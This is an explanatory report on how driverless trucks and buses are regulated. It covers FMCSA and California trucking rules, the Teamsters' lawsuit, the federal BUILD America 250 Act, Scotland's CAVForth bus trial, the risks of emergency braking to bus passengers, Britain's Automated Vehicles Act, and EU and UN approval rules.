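NHTSA sets the standards for how trucks and cars are built. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates the companies that run trucks across state lines and their drivers. Its rules generally apply to vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, according to the law firm Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. A loaded articulated truck can weigh 80,000 pounds.

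Many of these rules assume a driver. A trucker may drive for at most 11 hours before taking a 10-hour break, must check that the truck is safe before setting off, and must follow an officer's instructions at a roadside inspection. In 2018 FMCSA decided that its rules do not require a human driver, according to *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, from Rep. Fong's office. If nobody is in the cab, the limit on driving hours applies to no one. Inspections are harder to give up, because a worn brake is just as dangerous without a driver. Somebody at the depot has to check the truck before it leaves, and the truck still has to respond to inspectors on the road.

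The rule on warning triangles caused the most trouble. When a truck stops on a highway, the driver must place triangles or similar devices in three spots within ten minutes, as the industry association AVIA explained in a letter to Congress. A truck with no one aboard can't do this. In 2023, Aurora and Waymo, which once also developed driverless trucks, asked FMCSA for permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024, and Aurora sued. In October 2025, FMCSA granted driverless trucks a temporary waiver to use beacons.

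The one advantage of triangles is that they stand behind the truck and so can warn drivers earlier. On a straight divided highway the farthest one is about 200 feet back, which gives a driver at 65 mph two more seconds of warning. Near a bend or the top of a hill it can be up to 500 feet away, where approaching drivers can't yet see the truck or its beacon. But a beacon starts flashing immediately, while a truck driver has ten minutes to put the triangles out. In that time about 170 vehicles could pass in a lane that carries 1,000 an hour. Beacons are probably at least as good as triangles on a straight road and worse when the truck has stopped just beyond a bend.

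### California lifts its ban

California's earlier rules excluded vehicles by weight and those with authority to operate between states, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. It was the only state that prohibited large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions objected, according to E&E News' *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to keep driverless heavy trucks off the roads, Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters. Newsom said the DMV already had enough authority to regulate them. The DMV published its formal proposal in April 2025, revised it twice, and received final approval on April 28, 2026, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*.

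A truck company now has to go through the same three stages as a robotaxi company, but with ten times the mileage:

| Stage | Test miles needed first | Minimum share in California |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None on public roads | None |
| Testing without a driver | 500,000 with a safety driver | 100,000 |
| Deployment | Another 500,000 without a driver | 100,000 |

The remaining miles can come from other states if the company gives California the same reports on that testing as it must for testing within the state. Aurora could try to count some of its Texas miles towards the driverless stage, but nearly all of its Texas miles were driven with an observer in the cab, and it isn't clear that the DMV would accept them as driverless.

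The mileage is at best a screening test, because an average human truck driver would probably also cover 500,000 miles without an injury crash. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on its review of the safety case. Before it grants a deployment permit, it must be satisfied that the truck poses no "unreasonable risk", which, as Covington points out, the rules don't define.

California also bars the trucks from doing household removals and from carrying oversize loads, bulk liquids in tankers or hazardous materials that require a warning placard. Without a driver, they must stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fuel stations. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV justified this road restriction by citing the complexity of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and urban cores.

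The California DMV testing rules also cover road closures. If police or road crews divert a driverless truck, a remote worker must follow their directions and may not rely only on an ordinary map app, which won't show where a heavy truck can legally go. If the detour may be too low or too narrow for the truck, the company has to park it legally while somebody checks. This is sensible, but it requires the truck to find a legal parking place before it reaches the low or narrow section.

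Companies must send the DMV monthly reports on mileage, system failures and hard braking, and on driverless vehicles that get stuck in a traffic lane. Two of these measures have gaps:

- Safety drivers' takeovers count only if they respond to a malfunction or degraded performance. The DMV dropped its older "disengagement" reports, which covered precautionary takeovers too, because it found them uninformative. But the software in the Cruise dragging crash had no malfunction. If a truck misreads a work zone while everything functions as designed, the company might decide that the takeover isn't reportable.
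- A braking event counts only if the truck slows by more than 16.4 feet per second squared for at least half a second. A loaded truck that just meets the federal stopping standard averages about 15.5 in an emergency stop. It could brake almost as hard as it can without triggering a report.

The DMV issued the first truck permits to Aurora and Kodiak in August 2026. Both companies must keep a safety driver at the wheel. Kodiak soon had a handful of trucks on the road, mostly around its office in Mountain View, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

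### Texas asks for much less

Texas passed a law in 2017 that let driverless vehicles use its roads without a special permit if they were insured and could obey traffic law. Aurora therefore needed no state permit for its 2025 launch. A second law, passed in 2025, requires companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before they carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver.

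In Texas, an applicant mainly has to certify facts such as that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. It must also supply a plan for first responders. The state sets no minimum test mileage and doesn't ask for a safety case, but it can suspend or restrict an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Companies can therefore start much sooner than in California, but the state has less evidence of safety when they do.

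### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California (2026) sued the DMV on August 5, days before the first permits. The union mainly argues that the DMV skipped a required economic study. A California agency has to prepare a detailed study before it adopts a rule with costs or benefits of $50 million or more in the first year. The DMV put the cost at $5.8 million and didn't do one. The union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs and almost $576 million when indirect costs are included, according to Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*.

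The estimates differ so much largely because the union includes what companies would spend on trucks, buildings, test drivers and technicians to enter California. The DMV could object that this spending is voluntary, since the rules only permit the trucks. But the threshold covers benefits as well as costs, and new investment is presumably one of the benefits of lifting a ban. Even a fifth of the union's direct figure would exceed $50 million, so the argument is serious, although a handful of test trucks in August doesn't suggest an annual total near $288 million.

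The union also says that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 drivers in California, while the DMV said its rules were unlikely to eliminate any. The DMV may well be right about the first year, because a company has to complete a million test miles before it can deploy. Its claim is hard to believe over 20 years, because much of these trucks' appeal is that they have no driver to pay. Rep. Vince Fong, a California Republican who wrote the truck provisions now before Congress, cites a national shortage of 80,000 drivers in 2021. Driverless trucks could fill vacancies without putting anyone out of work, but only until there are more trucks than vacancies.

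The union says the DMV ignored the danger to other motorists from vehicles up to 16 times heavier than a robotaxi. The point about weight is sound, because at the same speed a vehicle 16 times heavier carries 16 times the energy into a crash. The union also cites Waymo's incidents, which are weaker evidence because Aurora and Kodiak use different software. Their trucks will still have to deal with the same closed freeway lanes, though.

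The DMV and the state's finance department, which is also a defendant, declined to comment on the suit. When the DMV adopted the rules, its director, Steve Gordon, said they would support the industry's growth "by enhancing public safety and transparency". *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) quotes Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, calling them "a major unlock for freight innovation". *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accuses the union of obstruction but, like Gordon's and Burnette's statements, does not answer the procedural complaint.

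A win for the union wouldn't necessarily keep the trucks out for long, because the DMV could do the study and adopt the same rules again. The union wants the court to set aside the amended regulations, which also include stricter reporting and permit rules for robotaxis. Unless the court separated those from the truck rules, a win would also weaken the state's oversight of Waymo.

No ruling has been reported since the union filed the suit. The next governor may reverse the truck rules before the court decides. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Xavier Becerra promised during the campaign for governor to reverse them if elected.

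### The BUILD America 250 Act

The truck provisions in Congress are a small part of a five-year, $580 billion transport bill. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the bill 62 to 2 on May 22, 2026, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite that title, the bill still had to pass both the full House and the Senate as of mid-June. Congressional leaders hoped to enact it by September 30, when the existing transport law was due to expire.

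The bill gives the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for automated trucks and buses. To meet it, a manufacturer would need a safety case showing that its vehicle provides "an equivalent or greater level of safety" compared with one driven by a human. The manufacturer would then certify its own compliance, as it does for other federal standards. The bill also has some more specific rules:

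- The manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck takes on the driver's legal duties while the truck is driving itself.
- A human operator must be aboard any vehicle that mainly carries children or that carries placarded hazardous materials.
- Remote staff and dispatchers must be in the United States, which would rule out overseas centres like Waymo's in the Philippines.
- Time spent monitoring a truck remotely counts as driving time under the hours rules. California applies those rules to remote drivers but not to assistants who only give advice.
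- Any truck, with or without a driver, may use cab-mounted beacons in place of triangles, which would end the dispute for good.

The bill would do less to override state law than Fong's office suggests in describing it as a federal framework "over state laws requiring human drivers". Sidley explains that it mostly extends an existing procedure that lets FMCSA override state truck safety rules that are stricter than federal ones. To override such a rule, the agency must find that it has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. FMCSA has seldom used this power, so California's mileage requirements would probably survive at first.

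The industry strongly supports the bill. Burnette said it gives the department the tools to oversee a large rollout, according to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*. UL Standards & Engagement recommends its own standard, UL 4600, as a way to build the required safety case. One truck driver, however, wants Congress to keep drivers in automated trucks, according to Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026). Fong's earlier bill, introduced in July 2025, raised questions about what a truck with no one aboard does after a crash, according to the American Society of Safety Professionals' *AMERICA DRIVES Act Aims to Regulate Autonomous Freight Trucks Across the U.S* (2025).

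### What would count as equivalent?

The bill lets the department decide how to test equivalence to a human driver. Nobody can test this the way an inspector tests a brake standard, by stopping a truck from 60 mph and measuring the distance.

Crash statistics can't provide the proof before launch. Suppose the department required 95% confidence that a truck's injury crash rate is below the human rate of 0.36 per million miles. A truck with half that rate would have to drive about 58 million miles to have an 83% chance of passing, more than 100 times Aurora's driverless total. A truck as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing, however far it drove. The department would therefore have to accept weaker statistical evidence or rely mainly on engineering tests and simulation.

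The department would also have to choose which human drivers to compare the truck with. If truck drivers' rate on interstates were 0.18, half their average for all roads, a driverless truck with a rate of 0.25 would beat that average but still be more dangerous than the interstate drivers it replaced. And if a truck is better than people at avoiding rear-end crashes but worse in work zones, the department must decide whether the improvement can make up for the added danger to road workers, who would have good reason to object if it did.

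Sidley also suggests that if a driverless vehicle has to be at least as safe as a human-driven one, keeping a person aboard school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous loads might make them less safe than they could be. This reasoning assumes that the person only drives, when somebody also has to get the children off a bus that has caught fire.

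## Scotland's CAVForth bus and the driverless buses that followed

From May 2023 to February 2025, passengers could cross the Forth Road Bridge near Edinburgh on a full-size bus that did most of its own driving. The CAVForth project described its system as Level 4, but each bus had two staff aboard, one more than an ordinary bus. The service closed because too few people used it.

Removing the driver is harder on a bus than on a truck. A bus driver also looks after the passengers, and an emergency stop that protects someone in the road can injure people on board.

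### Fourteen miles with a crew of two

The service, AB1, linked a park-and-ride site at Ferrytoll in Fife with Edinburgh Park, a business district on the city's western edge. The trip took about 25 minutes with one stop, according to *Launching the UK’s First Autonomous Bus Service*, a booklet by Stagecoach, which ran the service. The buses travelled at up to 50 mph in ordinary traffic on motorways, main roads and bus lanes. The British firm Fusion Processing had fitted its driving system to all five buses, which were 36-seat single-deckers.

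A safety driver sat at the wheel throughout, as British trial rules required. A second employee, the "captain", took tickets and helped passengers. Both were professional drivers, and they swapped roles to relieve the monotony, according to ITPro's *Meet the CAVForth project*.

In 2023 the system could handle about 90% of the route. Staff drove the bus out of the depot and through a few other places. The Courier reported that they took over near both ends of the route, so people drove some of the slow stretches around the terminals, while the computer drove across the bridge and along the motorways. This is modest evidence that awkward local roads are harder for such a system than a well-prepared highway.

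CAVForth said the safety driver was "never expected" to have to take control while the system was driving. A sister trial in Oxfordshire gives reason to doubt that this would hold on other roads. It put the same driving system in a 15-seat minibus, and staff had to intervene "quite often", according to *MultiCAV Project Partner Perspectives on the Mi-Link Autonomous Bus Services* (Clark, Gangoiti and Parkhurst, 2024). UWE Bristol's *The MultiCAV Autonomous Bus Services* reports that some staff took over to avoid over-cautious braking, or at junctions where human drivers normally take risks.

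Independent experts audited CAVForth's safety case, which made much the same five main claims as Aurora's. The service's mileage adds little to that case, since ten 14-mile trips a day for the life of the service would come to about 90,000 miles, roughly a fifth of Aurora's driverless total.

### What a fixed route makes easier

A bus on a fixed route needs no route planning, and engineers can map every lane and stop in advance and rehearse each junction in simulation. They can also ask the road authority to change the road. For AB1, Transport Scotland repainted markings, added six cameras and upgraded some traffic lights to broadcast their status to the bus, so that it didn't have to rely on its own cameras alone.

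The Oxfordshire trial shows why such work matters. The minibus slowed for roadside plants because it couldn't recognise that they were harmless, and had trouble with worn markings that a human driver could manage. It also sometimes lost the outside connections it needed to drive itself. One day the service started late because nobody on site had the password for a laptop.

Changing the road makes most sense where many buses use it. According to the Scottish Government's *M8 bus lane statistics* (2025), AB1 used a new bus lane on the M8 motorway that cost £2.85 million, £1 million of it from the CAVForth grant. An average of 18 buses a day used the lane in the year to April 2025. If it lasts 20 years at that level of traffic, it will have cost about £22 per bus journey.

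When a road closes, a bus on a fixed route also has fewer options than a robotaxi, which can choose another street. The bus still has to reach its stops, and a diversion may take it outside its mapped area. Stagecoach expected future captains to be trained drivers who could take the wheel in such cases.

### Why passengers liked it and still didn't use it

Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues surveyed 490 passengers during the first two months for *How Autonomous Bus Trials Affect Passengers’ Views*. About 95% felt that the bus drove safely. Asked how likely they were to recommend such services, 71% answered 9 or 10 out of 10. But only 38% said they would have felt comfortable with no staff on board.

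These opinions come from people who chose to try the bus and had a safety driver in front of them. They show that these passengers found the ride acceptable, but they are not evidence that the software was safe. The survey was also an early warning about demand, because 83% of respondents were riding to try out the technology and fewer than 6% were commuting.

The partners had advertised room for more than 10,000 passengers a week, with a bus up to every 20 minutes. The Courier reported that only ten services a day were running by the end. If that means ten single trips, they offered about 2,500 seats a week.

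The partners said "passenger adoption" had fallen short of expectations, according to BBC's *'World first' driverless bus service to be dropped*. Stagecoach had chosen the route before the pandemic to serve a busy business park, and many of the park's commuters then stopped travelling. Passengers from Fife also had to change at Ferrytoll and again at Edinburgh Park to reach the city centre, while other buses went there more directly. Stagecoach said it had always planned to finish in early 2025, when the project funding ended, but stronger demand would have given it a reason to continue.

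In March 2025 Stagecoach withdrew from all its automated vehicle projects to concentrate on ordinary buses, according to *Blow for autonomous bus plans as Stagecoach pulls out of trials* (Stonham, 2025). That left projects in Fife and Cambridge needing another operator. According to Edinburgh Napier University, the Fife project was meant to take the buses into urban streets, compare them with manually driven ones and test remote help for passengers.

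### When the emergency stop causes the injury

Most bus passengers have no seat belt, and some are standing. When the bus brakes, they keep moving forward until their grip, their feet or something in front of them slows them down. Deceleration in an emergency stop can easily exceed 20 feet per second squared. *Identifying and Characterizing Types of Balance Recovery Strategies Among Females and Males* (Xu, Silvano and colleagues, 2021) cites recommended deceleration limits of 3.3 feet per second squared for people standing without support and 6.6 for people holding a handrail.

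The distances below use the same formula as for Aurora's trucks, without the reaction time:

| Braking | Deceleration (ft/s²) | Distance from 25 mph | Distance from 50 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for standing without support | 3.3 | 205 feet | 820 feet |
| Limit for standing with a handrail | 6.6 | 102 feet | 410 feet |
| Emergency stop | 23 | 29 feet | 117 feet |

A bus often has much less room than the gentler stops require. *The Transport for London Bus Safety Standard* (Knight, Dodd and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 48 fatal collisions involving London buses. In about 87% of cases, the pedestrian became a recognisable danger less than two seconds before impact. A bus at 25 mph covers 73 feet in two seconds, so only hard braking would stop it in time.

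For the passengers, the danger depends heavily on what they are doing at that moment. Dodd, Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Bus Safety Standard*, studied camera footage of 238 braking incidents on London buses:

| Passenger | Number aboard | Injured | Share injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seated normally | 2,787 | 78 | 2.8% |
| Seated sideways or otherwise out of position | 50 | 7 | 14.0% |
| Standing | 261 | 35 | 13.4% |
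| Moving about the bus | 66 | 14 | 21.2% |
| Sitting down or getting up | 26 | 8 | 30.8% |

The researchers were looking for incidents in which someone fell, so these shares overstate the risk in an average hard stop. The shares are still useful for comparing passengers. A bus can reduce the danger by waiting to pull away until everybody is seated or holding a handrail, but a driverless bus needs a reliable way to check this.

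The incidents injured an average of 0.6 passengers each, mostly with minor injuries. If designers treat a pedestrian's death as 100 times worse than one of these injuries, braking hard is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 0.6% chance of preventing a death. The rule is defensible, but near that threshold it would cause more than 160 needless emergency stops for every life saved, and each stop could injure passengers.

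London's research on automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a human driver fails to, found a similar conflict. Dodd and colleagues expect a large overall benefit, mainly for pedestrians, but a slight net loss for bus passengers. Knight and colleagues found that the added risk to passengers came almost entirely from false alarms, and proposed a limit of one per 600,000 km (about 373,000 miles). At ten trips a day, AB1 would have needed more than seven years to drive that far. The later study, which had far more data, found that the overall benefit would remain strong with up to twice as many false alarms.

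Passengers can fall even when a vehicle brakes from low speed. In February 2020, a small EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, made an emergency stop from 7.1 mph and a passenger fell to the floor. A slight deviation in the steering had triggered the stop, according to Smart Columbus (2020), which ran the service. NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states, Mishra reported. The plan for resuming service included seat belts, warning signs and reminders to hold on, according to Smart Cities Dive. Seat belts are practical on a small shuttle, but they don't protect standing passengers on a crowded city bus.

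Leaving longer gaps and slowing earlier near people who might step out is better than having to brake hard, but it makes the trip slower. About 26% of CAVForth's passengers thought the braking was too abrupt, and 15% thought the bus drove too slowly for the conditions.

### What the driver costs and what an attendant saves

A driver also checks fares, lowers the wheelchair ramp, deals with fights and notices when someone is ill. Without a driver, passengers can still pay by card at the door, a powered ramp can extend automatically, and a remote worker can talk to passengers over an intercom. But a remote worker can't help someone off the floor or push a wheelchair up a ramp.

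The financial case depends mostly on whether an attendant has to stay. Suppose that of every £100 it costs to run an ordinary bus, £45 goes on the driver, which is roughly typical in a high-wage country, £25 on fuel, tyres and maintenance, and £30 on everything else. CAVForth hoped to cut fuel, tyre and maintenance costs by up to 25%, and running times by 10% through faster boarding, according to ITPro. The automated rows below leave out the cost of the driving system itself:

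| Staffing | Staff | Fuel, tyres and maintenance | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bus with a driver | £45 | £25 | £30 | £100 |
| Safety driver and captain, no savings | £90 | £25 | £30 | £145 |
| Captain only, with all the hoped-for savings | £40.50 | £18.75 | £30 | £89 |
| Nobody aboard, one remote worker for ten buses | £4.50 | £18.75 | £30 | £53 |

Paying a captain a driver's wage therefore reduces the saving from £47 to £11 in every £100 of running costs. If the bus costs £250,000 a year to run, that leaves about £27,000 a year for sensors, computers, mapping and technical support.

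Even £11 looks optimistic. Cutting AB1's running time by 10% would require boarding to take two and a half minutes less, on a route with three stops and few passengers. Stagecoach's booklet gave a target of cutting fuel use by only 10%, which would save £1.20 if fuel accounts for £12 of the £25.

Stagecoach acknowledged that lower staff costs were unlikely in this kind of service and hoped for better safety and customer service instead. Those may be good reasons to automate a bus, but the cost of the equipment is harder to justify without savings on staff.

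### Services without a driver

Before 2025, most automated public transport was much smaller and slower than AB1. Fonzone and colleagues reviewed trials including an eight-passenger shuttle in Norway that averaged 11 mph and shuttles in Germany that ran at 5 to 9 mph. They also covered full-size, 12-metre buses in China, but these travelled at only about 12 mph in mixed traffic.

Japan changed its traffic law in April 2023 to allow Level 4 services with a permit from the local public safety commission. The town of Eiheiji began one that May with nobody from the operator on board. Its vehicles are converted seven-seat golf carts that travel at up to 7.5 mph along about 1.2 miles of a former railway line, now a path for pedestrians and cyclists. In October 2023 one of them hit an unattended bicycle that its camera software had failed to recognise. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped until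 the following March.

The city of Hitachi has a closer equivalent to AB1. In February 2025 a mid-sized bus began Level 4 commercial service there, at up to 25 mph on 3.8 miles of dedicated busway. The operator kept a member of staff on board at first, so it did not yet get the full saving in labour.

In Singapore, the Chinese company WeRide removed the safety officer from a small shuttle at Resorts World Sentosa in July 2025, with approval from the Land Transport Authority. The shuttle follows a short fixed loop between hotels. WeRide said it had completed a year there without a safety incident, but an officer was on board for most of that year.

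Removing the driver from a small shuttle doesn't necessarily save labour per passenger. In Eiheiji, one remote supervisor can watch three carts with 21 seats between them. At 7.5 mph, each hour of supervision provides at most about 158 seat-miles. An ordinary 36-seat bus that covered AB1's route in 25 minutes would provide about 1,200 seat-miles per hour of driving, nearly eight times as many.

Small shuttles are also difficult to use for ordinary bus services. When the Oxfordshire partners tried to buy one in 2019, those on the market didn't meet British vehicle standards, were too slow for the surrounding traffic and lacked controls that a bus driver could easily use. Instead, the partners automated a conventional minibus, which could drive itself at up to 40 mph but still needed a person at the wheel.

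## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, European type approval and American self-certification

British trial rules required a safety driver at the wheel of every CAVForth bus. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal way to remove that driver in Great Britain, but the government must first decide that the vehicle can drive itself safely. In the United States, a company can put a driverless car on the road without any federal official judging how well it drives.

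### Who answers for the driving

The British Act came out of a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the bodies that recommend legal reforms. It sets a "self-driving test", which requires a vehicle to have a feature that lets it travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is watching it or the road in order to step in immediately, which rules out Level 2 systems. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

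If a vehicle passes, the Secretary of State for Transport can authorise it. One company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, becomes its "authorised self-driving entity" and answers for how it drives from then on. The Act divides the other responsibilities according to who is aboard:

| Person or company | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | How the vehicle drives, including after software updates |
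| Licensed operator, where nobody aboard is in charge | Problems during the journey, such as a breakdown |
| User-in-charge, where there is one | Insurance, roadworthiness and taking over when the vehicle asks |
| Passenger | None for the driving |

A user-in-charge is someone who sits in a position to drive but lets the vehicle drive itself. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, this person commits no offence. They lose that immunity if they ignore a request to take over until the time allowed runs out. A robotaxi passenger has no duty to take over. A separate 2018 law makes the insurer compensate injured people first and then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

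The government can fine the company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company must also collect and share safety data, according to a briefing from the road safety charity PACTS (2024). Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or suffers a serious injury as a result. The offence is meant to deter omissions such as Cruise leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

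In Britain, independent inspectors can investigate incidents, much as inspectors already do for air accidents. They work out what happened and how to prevent it from happening again, without assigning blame. This should make engineers more willing to talk to them, although the company still answers to the regulator.

### Permits and the first London rides

Most of the Act is not yet in force, and the government plans to bring in the rest in the second half of 2027. In the meantime, it has started a permit scheme for automated passenger services. In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, the transport minister Lightwood (2026) presented the scheme as a way to support economic growth as well as safety.

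Britain's pilot scheme for automated passenger services opened on May 15, 2026. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) handles applications and consults the police before granting a permit. A permit lasts up to five years and replaces the usual taxi or bus licensing. The local licensing authority must also consent to any taxi-like service. The operator's safety case must include a plan for incidents, and the operator must tell first responders how to stop, secure and recover the vehicle, according to Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance*.

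Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, but not under this scheme. Transport for London licensed their cars as private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible. The approval covers up to 15 cars for a year (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). When the service began, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

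### A standard for one driver, applied to a fleet

The Act aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase closely follows British law on careless driving, under which a court decides whether one person, on one occasion, drove as a competent and careful driver would. A court can usually decide that from a video and a few witnesses. Estimating how often a whole population of such drivers would crash is much harder.

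The Law Commissions had also considered requiring vehicles to be safer overall than the average driver, which is the easiest standard to measure, or as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, which is the most demanding. The "careful and competent" standard lies somewhere between these two. Its exact position depends on how much of the average driver's crash rate comes from drunk, tired or distracted drivers.

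Suppose impaired and distracted people do 10% of all driving and are six times as likely to crash per mile as careful drivers. If careful drivers have a crash rate of 1, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. An automated fleet that crashes 25% less than average has a rate of about 1.13, which is higher than the careful drivers' rate, so it fails the British standard. If impaired and distracted people do only 5% of the driving, the average is 1.25 and the fleet's rate is 0.94, so it passes. Nobody knows the true share well enough to say whether such a fleet would pass.

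The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in June 2026, sets out ten draft safety principles for consultation. Under these, a vehicle should obey traffic law, including temporary restrictions at roadworks. It should anticipate hazards, behave predictably, respond to instructions from emergency services and stay within its design limits. It should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group of road users, so fewer injuries to car passengers couldn't make up for more injuries to cyclists.

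The department decided against a numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to test one. About 1,600 people a year die on British roads, or roughly one for every 210 million vehicle miles. A fleet would need to drive about 630 million miles without a death to show that it beats this average, by the rule of thumb that RAND's researchers used. Fifteen cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take more than 800 years to cover that distance.

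Officials would instead test for behaviours associated with good driving. The department reasons that if a vehicle shows these behaviours, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This is the weakest step in its argument. A driving examiner can infer a lot from 40 minutes with a human learner, because people who handle ordinary traffic well usually also know not to drive off with someone under the car. Software may drive well in ordinary traffic, as Cruise's did for most of its five million miles, and still make that mistake.

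The department reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, in its work on automated lane keeping, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This definition is more specific, and it at least identifies real people whom researchers could test in a simulator.

### One cut-in under UN Regulation 157

Regulators have defined careful driving numerically for a few motorway situations. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h (37 mph), and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph) and allowed automated lane changes.

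The regulation's guidance includes a model of how a competent and careful driver responds when another vehicle cuts in. The driver notices once the other vehicle has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. They take 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, which is a hard stop on a dry road.

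Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h when a van doing 40 km/h starts to move into its lane. The car is closing on the van at 5.6 metres per second. The model driver uses up the gap as follows:

1. During the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres.
2. While the braking builds up, it shrinks by another 2.9 metres.
3. Under full braking, it shrinks by 0.7 metres before the car has slowed to the van's speed.

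The driver therefore needs a gap of 10 metres. If the van starts to cut in 12 metres ahead, the model driver avoids it, so the collision counts as avoidable and the automated car must avoid it too. If the van is only 8 metres ahead, the model driver has barely begun to brake and hits it at a relative speed of about 18 km/h. A collision then counts as unavoidable, although the car must still try to reduce the harm.

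Software that started braking after half a second would need only 6.4 metres, so it could easily prevent the second collision. The main text of the regulation has a separate minimum rule for cut-ins, which assumes a much shorter reaction time of 0.35 seconds but gentler braking at 6 metres per second squared. The rule applies once the van's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. In this example, it requires the car to avoid a collision if the gap at that moment is more than 4.5 metres. If the van moves sideways at one metre per second in a typical lane, that corresponds to a gap of about 8.5 metres when the drift first became noticeable. The minimum rule is therefore slightly stricter than the model driver here, but it still doesn't require the car to avoid the 8-metre crash.

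A model of a human driver is a reasonable minimum standard but a poor target for a machine that reacts faster. The model also reacts too late. A good driver might have seen the van catching up with a slow truck and eased off before the van began to change lanes. A second model in the amended regulation partly addresses this by braking gently as the risk builds. Neither model helps with a police officer's hand signal or a dark junction, where the difficulty is understanding the scene rather than braking quickly.

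### European approval and the new UN regulation

The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area or between fixed points, as well as automated parking. The manufacturer submits its safety documentation to one member state's approval authority, which audits the company's safety management and has the vehicle tested. An approval is valid throughout the EU, but each country decides where the vehicles may operate.

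The rules were written for small series, so a manufacturer can make no more than 1,500 passenger cars of one approved type a year for the EU market. In a March 2025 plan for the car industry, the European Commission proposed lifting the limit for automated parking first and then opening approval to more uses.

The regulation also gives an indicative safety figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, or one per 300 million miles at an average of 30 mph. Showing that a fleet meets it would take about 900 million miles without a death. If 1,500 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would need 12 years to cover that distance. The figure is useful for comparing risks in a safety case, but the small-series limit makes it almost impossible to check on the road.

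On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, numbered 185, covers cars, vans, trucks and buses, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Britain's transport department expected it to come into force in early 2027.

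A manufacturer seeking approval under the UN regulation must provide a safety case and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The approval authority also examines the company's safety management system. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report on their performance. The regulation calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", so it has the same measurement problem as Britain's standard. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as proof that the technology works.

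The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries that don't use type approval. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that this regulation also relies on a safety case instead of a single pass mark. The United States belongs to the underlying agreement but doesn't have to adopt the regulation as law.

### Zoox and the American exemption

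American manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards. These standards cover things like brakes, mirrors and airbags, but none of them includes a test of how an automated system drives. Waymo's cars have ordinary controls, so they can meet the standards without special permission.

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. In 2022, before seeking exemptions, the company certified that the car met federal safety standards, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. In August 2025, NHTSA granted a limited exemption for demonstrations. The full exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 and excuses the car from parts of eight standards (NHTSA, 2026). This sequence is awkward for self-certification, because a manufacturer could declare its car compliant and later need an exemption.

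The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially. To get it, the company had to show that its vehicle was as safe overall as one that met all the standards. But NHTSA said in its decision that there are "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the driver and that it couldn't use an exemption to demand better driving. In practice, it could ask whether the car stops as quickly as one with a brake pedal, but not whether the software brakes when it should, as Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) explains.

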